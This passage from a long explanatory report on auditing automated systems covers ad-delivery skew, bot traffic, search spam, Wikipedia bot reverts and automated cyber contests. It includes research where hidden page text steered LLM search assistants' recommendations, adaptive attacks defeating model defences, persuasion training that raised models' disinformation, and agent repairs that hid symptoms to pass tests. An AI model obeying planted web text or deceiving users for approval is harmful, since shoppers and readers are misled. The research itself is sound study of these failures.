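For the last step, let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ the audience sizes, and s the share of women in both together. Then

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A Z above 1.96, or below −1.96, is significant at the usual 95% level. If women are 55% of one audience and 50% of the other, Z is 2.24 with 1,000 viewers of each advertisement but only 1.31 with 340. The formula assumes that the viewers are independent, but one person may account for several impressions, and only the platform can check this.

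### What the platform decides before anyone clicks

Ali and colleagues placed advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics with identical targeting. The bodybuilding advertisement went to an audience that was over 75% male, and the cosmetics advertisement went to one that was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the team swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, and neither sex's click rate changed significantly.

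They then made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among American users generally, the audience for the "masculine" squares was about 60% male, and the audience for the "feminine" ones was about 45% male. Viewers couldn't have caused this by reacting differently to the pictures. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

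The same thing happened with job advertisements. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own advertisements and may not hold for every advertisement for lumberjacks.

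A platform that shows a job advertisement mostly to one sex could reply that it was finding people qualified for the work, and US law lets an employer prefer candidates with qualifications the job genuinely requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an audit designed to answer that defence by pairing jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed. Domino's and Instacart both employ delivery drivers, but 98% of the Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the platform matched people to jobs by qualification alone, the audiences for the two advertisements should include about the same proportion of women.

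The test detected no difference on LinkedIn, but on Facebook the Domino's advertisement went to a significantly higher proportion of men. Overall, Imana and colleagues found skew on Facebook that qualifications couldn't justify, and none on LinkedIn. The LinkedIn result doesn't rule out a small skew. With 340 impressions per advertisement, about the smallest sample in the study, the test could detect only gaps of roughly 7.5 percentage points or more. Many of the samples were much larger and could reveal smaller gaps.

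### What an outside audit cannot see

A paired audit removes the effect of crowding out instead of measuring it, because rival bidders affect both advertisements equally. If the Domino's and Instacart advertisements had both reached audiences that were 70% male, the test would have found no skew. LinkedIn's result therefore doesn't establish that women saw as many job advertisements as men. An auditor who suspects crowding out should vary the budget, as Ali and colleagues did, but still wouldn't see who made the competing bids.

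The platform's predictions are hidden too. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that past clicks might explain the skew on Facebook, for instance if men had clicked on more Domino's advertisements. She argued that Facebook would then be overruling advertisers who had asked for a broad audience. Outsiders can't check whether past clicks explain the skew, though Facebook could do so from its own records.

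Publishing the platform's code would help less than it might seem. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that in the case they studied, a regulator would have found a program that minimised advertisers' costs and did not mention women.

These audits also do not measure the effect on people's lives. If women had received as many impressions of the science careers advertisement as men, and had clicked at the same rate, they would have clicked about 970 more times. Nobody knows how many of those clicks would have led to a degree or a job.

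### Meta's delivery changes after the 2022 settlement

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case in which the US Justice Department alleged discrimination in housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which it later voluntarily extended to advertisements for jobs and credit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and reports the first independent test of its effects.

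The system compares two shares for each group. The *eligible share* is the group's share of all the advertising impressions that people who fit the advertiser's targeting received in the past thirty days. The *delivered share* is its share of the impressions of this particular advertisement. The variance is

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

added up over the groups. Women received about 44% of the impressions in the science careers test. If their eligible share had been 50%, the variance would have been about 6%.

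The settlement requires the variance by sex to be below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, and below 5% for 84.5% of them. For race, which is estimated from surnames and postcodes, the variance must be below 10% for 81% of these advertisements. An advertisement as uneven as the science careers one would meet the 10% limit.

While an advertisement runs, the system measures its variance and changes the bid for particular viewers to bring the two shares closer together. A higher bid can reach some women who would otherwise have seen a clothes shop's advertisement. The part of the system that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of each viewer and the latest variance, but doesn't receive individual viewers' race or sex.

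Imana and colleagues ran pairs of otherwise identical campaigns for real opportunities, one with the system and one without. The system reduced variance in delivery, as measured under the settlement. But advertisers paid more for each person reached, so fewer people saw an advertisement for the same money.

They also identify weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The rules count impressions instead of people. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an advertisement for a home appears once each to 600 men and 400 women. Showing it another 200 times to the same 400 women, or showing it to 200 fewer men, would bring the variance to zero without reaching any more women.

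The targets also give every advertisement equal weight, however many impressions it has. Suppose 83 of 1,000 advertisements have a million impressions each and the other 917 have a thousand each. Under the terms, Meta could meet the 91.7% target by correcting only the 917 smaller ones, leaving about 99% of all impressions uncorrected. This example is not evidence that Meta does so.

The settlement's official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, is unlikely to detect such problems. Meta proposed and pays the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculates the variances from grouped figures that Meta provides. It doesn't place test advertisements or receive information on costs.

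Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an advertisement's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost to advertisers. The higher cost therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for balanced delivery. Lambrecht and Tucker had earlier tried to correct an imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because a rule against discrimination barred job advertisements from excluding either sex.

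### Bots that view advertisements and filters that should stop them

Some viewers are automated programs. Advertisers use the term *invalid traffic* for views and clicks that they shouldn't count. It includes fraud, as when a website's owner uses bots to collect money for false views, and visits from harmless programs, such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines.

Advertisers pay verification firms to detect this traffic. A *pre-bid* filter checks the visitor before the auction, so the advertiser's bidding program can decline to bid. Other checks run after the advertisement has loaded. *General invalid traffic* is traffic that routine checks can catch, for example by comparing a visitor with published lists of known bots and data centres. Bots that imitate people require closer analysis.

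A filter's figures don't include the bots it misses. Suppose bots account for 100,000 of a million views and a filter catches 20,000 of them, so the reported rate is 2% when the true rate is 10%. If the bots then get better at hiding and the filter catches only 10,000, the reported rate falls to 1% even though the true rate hasn't changed. The verification firm DoubleVerify recorded a 44% drop in the violation rate for desktop advertisements in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, to 0.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That drop could mean there were fewer bots or that they were better hidden.

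The remedy, as with the voter lists in a delivery audit, is to start with visitors whose identity is already known. In 2025 the advertising analytics firm Adalytics did this with three known types of bot, including HTTP Archive, which collects copies of web pages. According to MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report*, the firm analysed over 1,000 terabytes of traffic from 2019 to 2025 and found advertisements from thousands of brands served to bots.

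Many of these bots identified themselves as bots. Adalytics found US Navy advertisements served to declared bots in Google's data centres, although the advertisements' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. It also found thousands of advertisements for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site. AdExchanger's *Adalytics* reports that some of the bots were on the industry's published lists of bots. According to PPC Land, in some cases a verification firm correctly identified the visitor as a bot and the advertisement still appeared.

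That last finding affects who is responsible. If the filter fails to recognise a bot, the fault lies in detection. If it recognises the bot and the advertisement appears anyway, then the warning came too late, or the bidding program or exchange didn't act on it. In *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, AdExchanger reports that more than a dozen industry sources, most of them anonymous, said such bots are among the easiest to spot.

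Adalytics chose bots it could identify, so its sample shows that filters fail but not how often they fail across all traffic. Advertisers may not have paid for the advertisements served to these bots, because a platform or verification firm can remove the views from the bill afterwards. To check, an auditor would have to match each bot's visit to the advertiser's invoice.

### When a bot is shopping for someone

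DoubleVerify (2025) reports that general invalid traffic rose 86% in the second half of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and links 16% of that traffic to AI bots such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Most of the rise must have had other causes. If invalid traffic rose from 100 to 186, AI bots made up about 30 of the new total, so they could explain at most about a third of the increase, even if there had been none the year before.

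DoubleVerify later found that AI bots made 15% of clicks in campaigns without protection, PPC Land reports. The figure came from tests of a product the company sells to deal with the problem. DoubleVerify counts these clicks as invalid even when no fraud is involved, because advertisers would otherwise misjudge how well their campaigns work.

That rule is reasonable for a crawler that collects text, since no customer is behind the visit. It is harder to apply to a language-model agent that someone has asked to find running shoes under $100. If the agent follows an advertisement and buys the shoes, an advertiser paying for sales has gained a customer, but one paying to make its brand familiar has gained nothing, because no person saw the advertisement. A filter that blocks every agent would turn that customer away, but admitting agents gives fraudsters a reason to disguise their bots as agents.

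For such visits, an auditor can separately record whether a person saw the advertisement, whether a person asked for the visit, and whether a purchase followed, rather than forcing the visits into one category. The website and the advertiser may be able to report whether a purchase followed, but usually only the agent's operator knows who asked for the visit.

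## Testing how ranking systems and the programs that write for them affect each other

A website's owner can try to rank high in search results or social media feeds instead of paying for advertisements. A *ranking system*, the program that decides which items people see first, can't directly measure whether a product review is honest or useful, so it relies on signals such as the words on the page, links from other sites and how often people click. Writers learn which signals count, and they and their programs produce more of them. The operator then changes the ranking, the writers adjust, and readers see the pages that still rank high.

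An invented example shows why the operator struggles to win. One site spends $1,000 testing vacuum cleaners and publishes the results. Another spends $50 generating a list of the same vacuum cleaners in the layout the ranking system favours. If first place earns $200 a week in commission, the list pays for itself in two days, while the tested review would need five weeks. If the search engine removes the list after four weeks, its owner has still made $750 and can start another, while the tested review may never earn back its $1,000. To discourage such lists, the search engine has to catch them before they pay for themselves.

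### The contest over search results

Designing pages to rank higher in search results is called *search engine optimisation* (SEO). Early spammers filled their pages with popular search words, and when search engines began counting links, spammers built networks of sites that linked to one another. Search engines prohibit both tricks but encourage other kinds of SEO, such as adding descriptions to images.

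To study this contest, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024, *Is Google Getting Worse?*) wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They looked for *affiliate links*, which earn a site commission when readers follow them to a shop. For comparison, they also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple word-matching formula to a fixed collection of popular web pages.

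| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |
| The whole collection | 2.35% | Not counted |

The 2.35% is a poor baseline, because most web pages don't recommend products. ChatNoir's 18% is a fairer comparison, but nobody writes pages to rank well on ChatNoir. If it became popular, writers would presumably learn its formula, and its results might become worse than Google's. According to the paper's abstract, the majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but none of these shares reaches half. In the introduction, the claim is narrower and covers only high-ranking product reviews.

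On average, pages in higher positions had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording. The correlation between position and the average number of affiliate links was almost perfect, but it was calculated from only 20 averages, each taken over thousands of pages. The number of affiliate links on a single page poorly predicts its position.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often disappeared within two weeks of a change. Affiliate links in Google's results also became less common after a change, then gradually became more common again before the next one. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, but the vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on all the commercial search engines.

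The number of affiliate links on Bing's most link-heavy results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues couldn't tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had only benefited from Google's changes. If a spam site loses its Google traffic and closes, it disappears from Bing too. An improvement in one search engine's results after it makes a change can therefore be due to a rival's changes.

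Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a respected title is profitable. The trade uses the term "parasite SEO" for placing content on a well-regarded site to benefit from its ranking. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google defends its policy against the practice, calls a European Commission investigation of its anti-spam efforts misguided, and says a German court dismissed a similar claim. The post is evidence of Google's position but not of the policy's effects. An independent evaluation would have to count both the spam that Google removed and the honest pages that lost their ranking.

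### Sellers who manipulate a language model's choice

A language model answering a shopper's question may recommend one or two products instead of listing twenty links. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested whether sellers could influence that choice through the text on their own pages. The researchers published 50 pages about fictional cameras, books and news stories. Some included text that was aimed at the language model and might be invisible to human readers. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity, two search services built on language models, for recommendations.

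When fictional cameras competed with real ones from established brands, Bing recommended the fictional ones 34.0% of the time. Adding manipulative text to their pages raised the rate to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. In another test, Bing recommended a manipulated camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable fictional rival. The paper's introduction describes this camera as having become 2.5 times more likely to be recommended. But Bing had always recommended both cameras before the manipulation, so the seller's advantage came entirely from Bing recommending the rival less often.

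Filtering out hidden commands wouldn't solve the problem. Nestaas and colleagues also tested *plugins*, outside tools that a language model can choose among, and found that wildly exaggerated claims about a tool or its competitors could get the tool chosen without any command, though ordinary praise didn't have this effect. Closely repeating the shopper's words also made manipulation more effective, yet matching a page to likely searches is standard SEO advice. The researchers concede that they can't say exactly where legitimate persuasion ends.

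Sellers in this position face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 1,000 shoppers ask an assistant for a camera, and two sellers offer equally good ones. The sales figures here are invented:

| | Seller B is honest | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A sells 500, B sells 500 | A sells 150, B sells 800 |
| Seller A manipulates | A sells 800, B sells 150 | A sells 300, B sells 300 |

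A can raise its sales by manipulating, from 500 to 800 if B is honest and from 150 to 300 if B manipulates too. B faces the same choice, so both manipulate and sell 300 each, although each would sell 500 if both were honest. The other 400 shoppers leave without a camera because the assistant gives no clear answer or they no longer trust it.

The experiments produced a similar pattern with four competing products. An honest seller could gain by starting to manipulate, no matter how many others already did, but products did worse overall as more sellers manipulated. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models available through Perplexity, often made no recommendation when it encountered several manipulated pages.

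However, these experiments measured recommendations, not sales. Suppose an assistant always recommends all four cameras and each shopper picks one at random, so every seller gets a quarter of the sales. If all four sellers then manipulate the assistant and it recommends only one camera at a time, each equally often, each seller's recommendation rate falls from 100% to 25%. Each seller still gets a quarter of the sales and loses only the cost of manipulating. The losses become serious if the assistant stops answering, as Claude 3 Opus often did, or if shoppers stop using it. Shoppers can be worse off even if total sales don't fall, because the assistant is choosing products by their wording instead of their quality.

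Sellers who compete repeatedly could in principle avoid manipulative text as long as their rivals did, much as the speculators in the trading simulations limited their orders. But they would need to notice when a rival started using it, which could be hard because the text may be invisible to people and doesn't have to be on the page that benefits. In one test, text on one news page caused Bing to cite only a different outlet in up to 25% of attempts. In 80% of those successes, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the text.

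All these pages were on the researchers' own website, and most of the requests told the assistant to search there. The tests therefore don't measure how hard it is to get a page to the language model in practice. This may be easy, because in half of a sample of popular searches Bing Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth place.

The products tested date from early 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers that it was adding protections, so the success rates don't apply to current assistants. Newer agents have other weaknesses. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace of 2025, buying agents strongly preferred the first offer, so sellers could win without misleading anyone. A test of a current assistant should let sellers rewrite their pages after each new defence, as in the adaptive tests that Trivedi and colleagues call for.

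### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

A seller might also train a language model on whatever its audience prefers, without wanting it to mislead anyone. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what such training does to honesty. The title is their term for competitive success at the expense of truthful and safe behaviour. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three tasks:

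1. The model reads a product description, a politician's biography or a news article, and writes two sales pitches, campaign speeches or social media posts. Its instructions tell it to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, choose the message they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on the majority's choice. In an extended version, they also train it to predict the audience's comments.
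4. The trained model competes against the untrained one on new material, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, checks both models' messages for faults.

The table gives the results of the extended version. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference to success.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Fault | Messages with fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
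| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Success and deception both rose in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular but less deceptive. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled. Both models also used more populist language in the speeches and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the posts.

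The abstract's figures need careful reading because some pairs combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama's simpler training, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from its extended training. The election figures combine results from two models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from one model trained in one way.

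The 14.0% rise is also very small in absolute terms, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o scored each set of pitches three times. In two rounds it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training, so nearly all of the rise comes from the other round. The researchers checked only 20 examples per fault by hand, far too few to detect scoring errors of a few pitches in a thousand.

The scoring questions were also narrow. GPT-4o counted a message as disinformation if it introduced a number that wasn't in the source. A post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80 would count, as would one that added a correct figure from elsewhere, but a false statement without a number would not. For sales, the question was whether the pitch recommended or excused unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether its claims were true.

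The simulated audience is the largest weakness. Its members were based partly on film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They picked one of two messages and couldn't check a claim, return a product or remember who had misled them. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won at least as often on average, but the link with deception weakened. Of the 20 measurements, which covered five faults in two models under two kinds of training, 18 rose with the first audience and 13 with the second. With the second audience, disinformation in election speeches didn't change on average, but Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 47% after extended training, a much firmer result than the 14% rise with the film characters.

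Training a model to please an audience therefore doesn't always make it less honest, because the effect depends on what the audience rewards. Real customers who can leave bad reviews may reward different things from simulated customers who can't.

In one test with real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. The significance calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result supports the idea that the training made pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the false claims were the reason.

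El and Zou describe their findings as a risk of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment did not test for a race. They trained each model once, on choices between its own drafts, for an audience that never changed. Testing for a race would require retraining rival models in turn for many rounds and letting the audience learn from being misled. It would also require a comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts, to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training.

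### Wikipedia's bots and the meaning of a revert

A count of harmful acts is useful only if the acts counted are actually harmful. Wikipedia lets approved bots edit its articles and keeps a public record of every edit, so anyone can find each *revert*, an edit that undoes an earlier one by restoring a previous version of the page.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and treated them as disagreements. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reverted other people an average of 3 times. The researchers concluded that bots meant to help the encyclopedia often undid each other's edits pointlessly, sometimes for years.

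The comparison of 105 with 3 can easily mislead, because bots make far more edits than people do. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits, and Tsvetkova and colleagues state that the higher count doesn't mean bots fight more. They also report that most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what such reverts were for. Its first example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 contributions by other bots on English Wikipedia in March 2013. Those bots had for years added links from each article to its versions in other languages. Wikidata, a central database, had made the links unnecessary, and Addbot's owner had approval to remove them. The earlier study's data ended in 2010, so it didn't include Addbot, but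 its method would have counted this clean-up as a very large conflict between bots.

Geiger and Halfaker then collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to 2016. In articles, the typical revert came 62 days after the edit it undid. On English Wikipedia, the median delay grew from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016, which is more consistent with old edits going out of date than with bots fighting. Of 244,793 reverts between bots in English articles, 93.2% received no response from the bot whose edit was undone. They conclude that the great majority of the supposed conflicts were routine and often cooperative work. Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so he wasn't neutral, but he and Geiger published their data and code.

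The two teams counted reverts differently, which explains why the 93.2% seems to contradict the earlier study's finding that bots tended to revert each other back and forth. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time across the encyclopedia, and analysed pairs that had exchanged more than five reverts. Geiger and Halfaker counted each pair separately on each page. If one bot corrects another's link in the article on Estonia, and a month later the other bot corrects the first bot's link in the article on Uzbekistan, Tsvetkova and colleagues would record an exchange, while Geiger and Halfaker would record two unanswered corrections.

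A rule for recognising a fight can be worked out from the bots' instructions. Suppose bot A sets a link to version *a* and bot B sets it to version *b*. If A accepts B's change, the record reads *a, b* and stops. If each bot's rule replaces the other's version, the record reads *a, b, a, b* and continues until somebody intervenes. A record of *a, b, a* proves that A rejects B's version but leaves open whether B will now give way. Four entries are the fewest that show both bots restoring their own version after the other replaced it. Mutual undoing is therefore a fight when three conditions hold:

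- Both programs are changing the same item, such as one link on one page.
- Each has restored its own version at least once after the other replaced it.
- No change in the facts or the agreed policy, and no plan shared by the operators, explains the reversals.

Two bots that each visit a page once a month can fight for years, so speed isn't one of the conditions. A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third usually requires someone to read the edit summaries and the discussions in which operators sought approval. Geiger and Halfaker found no universal way to separate conflict from maintenance using the edit records alone. In a real fight, the reverts look the same whether the operators disagree about what needs doing or only about how to do it.

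Addbot fails the second condition because the other bots didn't put the links back. The two advertisers that kept replacing each other at the top of Google's results for "arthritis" come closer to meeting the conditions, but Google's ranking may explain the changes. A review site that drops out after a Google update, rewrites its pages, returns and drops out again would meet all three conditions if Google was targeting it. Many spam sites disappear for good, but their owners may return under new names. An investigator who tracks only site names would count each disappearance as a lasting success for Google, even if the owner had returned.

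## Studying automated attack and defence, and the bystanders they harm

In computer security, some programs are designed to defeat others. Researchers can't release these programs on live networks, so they hold contests on isolated machines and score the results.

### Two contests, nine years apart

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has run the two largest contests. Each had seven finalists, whose systems had to work without human help.

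| | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge, final in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into rivals' copies of a set of programs while protecting one's own | Find and repair flaws, with no attacks on rivals |
| Software | Small programs on a simplified operating system | 24 real open-source projects |
| Points | Availability × security × successful attacks | Up to 6 for a repair, 2 for proving a flaw exists |
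| Winner's score | 270,042 | 392.8 |
| Last place | 236,248 | 9.6 |

In 2016 every machine ran the same programs. As *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) explains, a referee checked that each program still worked properly after a repair, since anyone can secure a program by switching it off. For each program in each round, a team earned

100 × A × S × E.

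A ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked at normal speed. S was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. E rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team broke into.

A team that did nothing, and that nobody attacked, therefore earned 200 points in a round. Installing a repair took the program offline for a round, so the team lost all 200. If rivals would otherwise have broken in every round, a team that installed the repair lost only 100 points in the first round and gained 100 in each later one. If they would never have broken in, it lost 200 points and gained nothing. After the contest, the third-placed team, Shellphish, simulated an entry that did nothing and claimed that it would have come third. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites this as a warning that a single security score can reward bad security. The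 simulation may also mean that automatic repairs were not yet worth their side effects.

The later contest removed the opponents. Most of its 63 scored flaws were planted, so that the language models inside the systems could not have met them in training. A system could prove a flaw by supplying an input that made the program fail, repair it, judge whether another tool's warning was genuine, and link findings that concerned the same flaw. Points fell by up to half as time ran out. Wrong answers also cost points, through a multiplier that fits the formula

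1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were correct. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible, at 50% it is about 6%, and at 25% it is about 32%.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), by the winners, Team Atlanta, describes the first contest as a proof of concept on a contrived kind of computer. The second contest required finalists to publish their systems so that others could use them.

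### Results and cost per task

The fullest analysis of the 2025 final is *SoK* by Cen Zhang and colleagues (not the Ethereum survey with the same short title). Several of its authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which helped fund the work, but they had access to the organisers' database and discussed the results with all seven teams.

According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Zhang and colleagues report that the systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 12 of them.

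The ranking mostly reflected which systems kept running. Three teams had severe failures during the 143 hours. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped both the second- and third-placed systems. The last-placed system ran out of memory after sending over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Trail of Bits took second place because Theori lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0.

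To separate skill from reliability, the researchers reran the challenges in a laboratory with simple tools. Ordinary *fuzzing*, which feeds a program varied inputs until it fails, found 34 of the 63 flaws. A general-purpose coding agent repaired 33 when given proof of each flaw. A system that only applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. That figure is easy to misuse, because a task isn't the same as a repaired flaw and seven systems worked on the same code. Each team could spend up to $135,000 on computing and language models, or $945,000 across all seven. If they had spent it all, the cost would have been about $22,000 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team's system repaired. No team used its full allowance, so the actual cost was lower. Neither calculation includes two years of development.

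Checking the repairs can cost far more than writing them. In the laboratory, the coding agent's language-model bill was $119.53. The agent repaired 53 flaws well enough to pass every automatic test, but experts found 20 of those repairs wrong. Some hid the symptom without fixing the flaw, and one stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images. The experts' review took one person-week. If that week costs $4,000, each of the 33 correct repairs costs about $125, including less than $4 for the language model.

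Neither contest shows how safe a real network would be, because the first used artificial software and the second had no live opponents. The 2025 results are also a poor guide to what current systems can do, because models have since become much better at finding flaws. A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. In July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a serious Windows flaw, and 26 days later a worm used that flaw to infect huge numbers of computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

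### Language-model attackers against defenders that respond

Some newer contests again include opponents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes one in which each team's agents attack the other side's services while defending identical ones. A team earns 100 points for capturing an ordinary target, or *flag*, and 200 for a more privileged one. It also earns 13 points every minute for each of its services that passes its checks, and loses 5 for each that fails.

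Under those rules, an hour of undisturbed service earns 780 points, nearly as many as eight ordinary captures. An agent that does nothing could again do well against a weak attacker, but it would lose at once to a strong one, because capturing the privileged flag on every service wins the match outright.

Francesco Balassone and colleagues ran 23 such matches for a 2025 paper, *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*. With two teams in each match, there were 46 cases. Defending agents repaired something in 25 of them (54.3%), while attacking agents gained a first foothold in 13 (28.3%). The defenders' successes fall to 11 (23.9%) if the service must also stay available, and to 7 (15.2%) if they must also keep out every intrusion. The study found no significant difference between attack and defence under these stricter definitions, but with so few matches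 it could easily have missed one.

The order of moves also affects the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences against the manipulation of language models. The original papers reported very low attack success rates for most of them. When attackers could adapt to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defenders could not respond, so the study shows how weak fixed defences are but not how a continuing contest would end.

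Researchers can follow a continuing contest by saving every version of both sides and testing them against one another. Suppose the first attacker succeeds in 50% of attempts against the first defender and 10% against the second, while the second attacker succeeds in 50% against the second defender. Both sides have improved, but someone who compared only the latest versions would see 50% each time and miss the change. Anyone still running the first defence would probably be in more danger than before.

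### A worm written to remove another worm

The Blaster worm began spreading through unpatched Windows computers on 11 August 2003. A week later somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which entered computers through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and was programmed to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia did its damage while searching for more computers to fix. Each infected machine sent a stream of small test messages to other addresses to see which ones answered. If 1,000 machines in an organisation each sent 100 messages of 92 bytes a second, they would produce about 74 megabits a second, most of the capacity of a typical office network at the time. Some network equipment also had to create a new record for every address the worm tried to reach, so it could fail before the network reached capacity. Downloads of the repair added to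 the load.

The overload disrupted Air Canada's check-in and call centre and slowed the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September the State Department, which had found Welchia on its computers, could not check visa applicants against its security database for several hours. The travellers waiting for flights and visas had no part in the contest between the worms, and their computers may have been well protected.

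Blaster gave Welchia's author a reason to act, but Welchia would have sent the same messages across a network where Blaster had never been, so the interaction between the two worms did not cause the overload. The copies of Welchia did degrade the network they shared, because none adjusted its searching to the number of other copies. A thousand copies could stop a network even though one was only a nuisance, so a test of one copy on one infected computer would have recorded a success.

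### Crawlers, website defences and human readers

Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines, now also collect training text for language models and fetch pages for AI assistants. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images, video and other media had grown 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated collection.

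Crawlers cost Wikimedia more per page than readers do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near readers, but crawlers request everything, including pages that only the central servers hold. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

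Steady traffic from crawlers leaves less capacity for sudden demand. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had over 2.8 million views in a day, and many people also played a long video of a 1980 debate. Network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. The video caused the surge, but Wikimedia found that crawlers had already raised the normal level of traffic.

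Website owners first ask crawlers to stay away, using a file that compliant crawlers follow. When that fails, they block the crawlers' addresses or limit how often each address can request a page. Some crawlers then spread their requests over thousands of addresses or pose as ordinary browsers. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching to a disguised crawler after sites blocked its declared one. Perplexity denied it and said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's.

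Bots disguised as people also distort traffic figures. In October 2025 Wikimedia improved its bot detection after unusually high apparent human traffic in May and June, and found that much of that traffic came from bots built to evade detection. On the corrected count, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Wikimedia partly attributed the decline to search engines and chatbots that answer questions without sending readers to the site, so the figure doesn't measure harm done by the defences.

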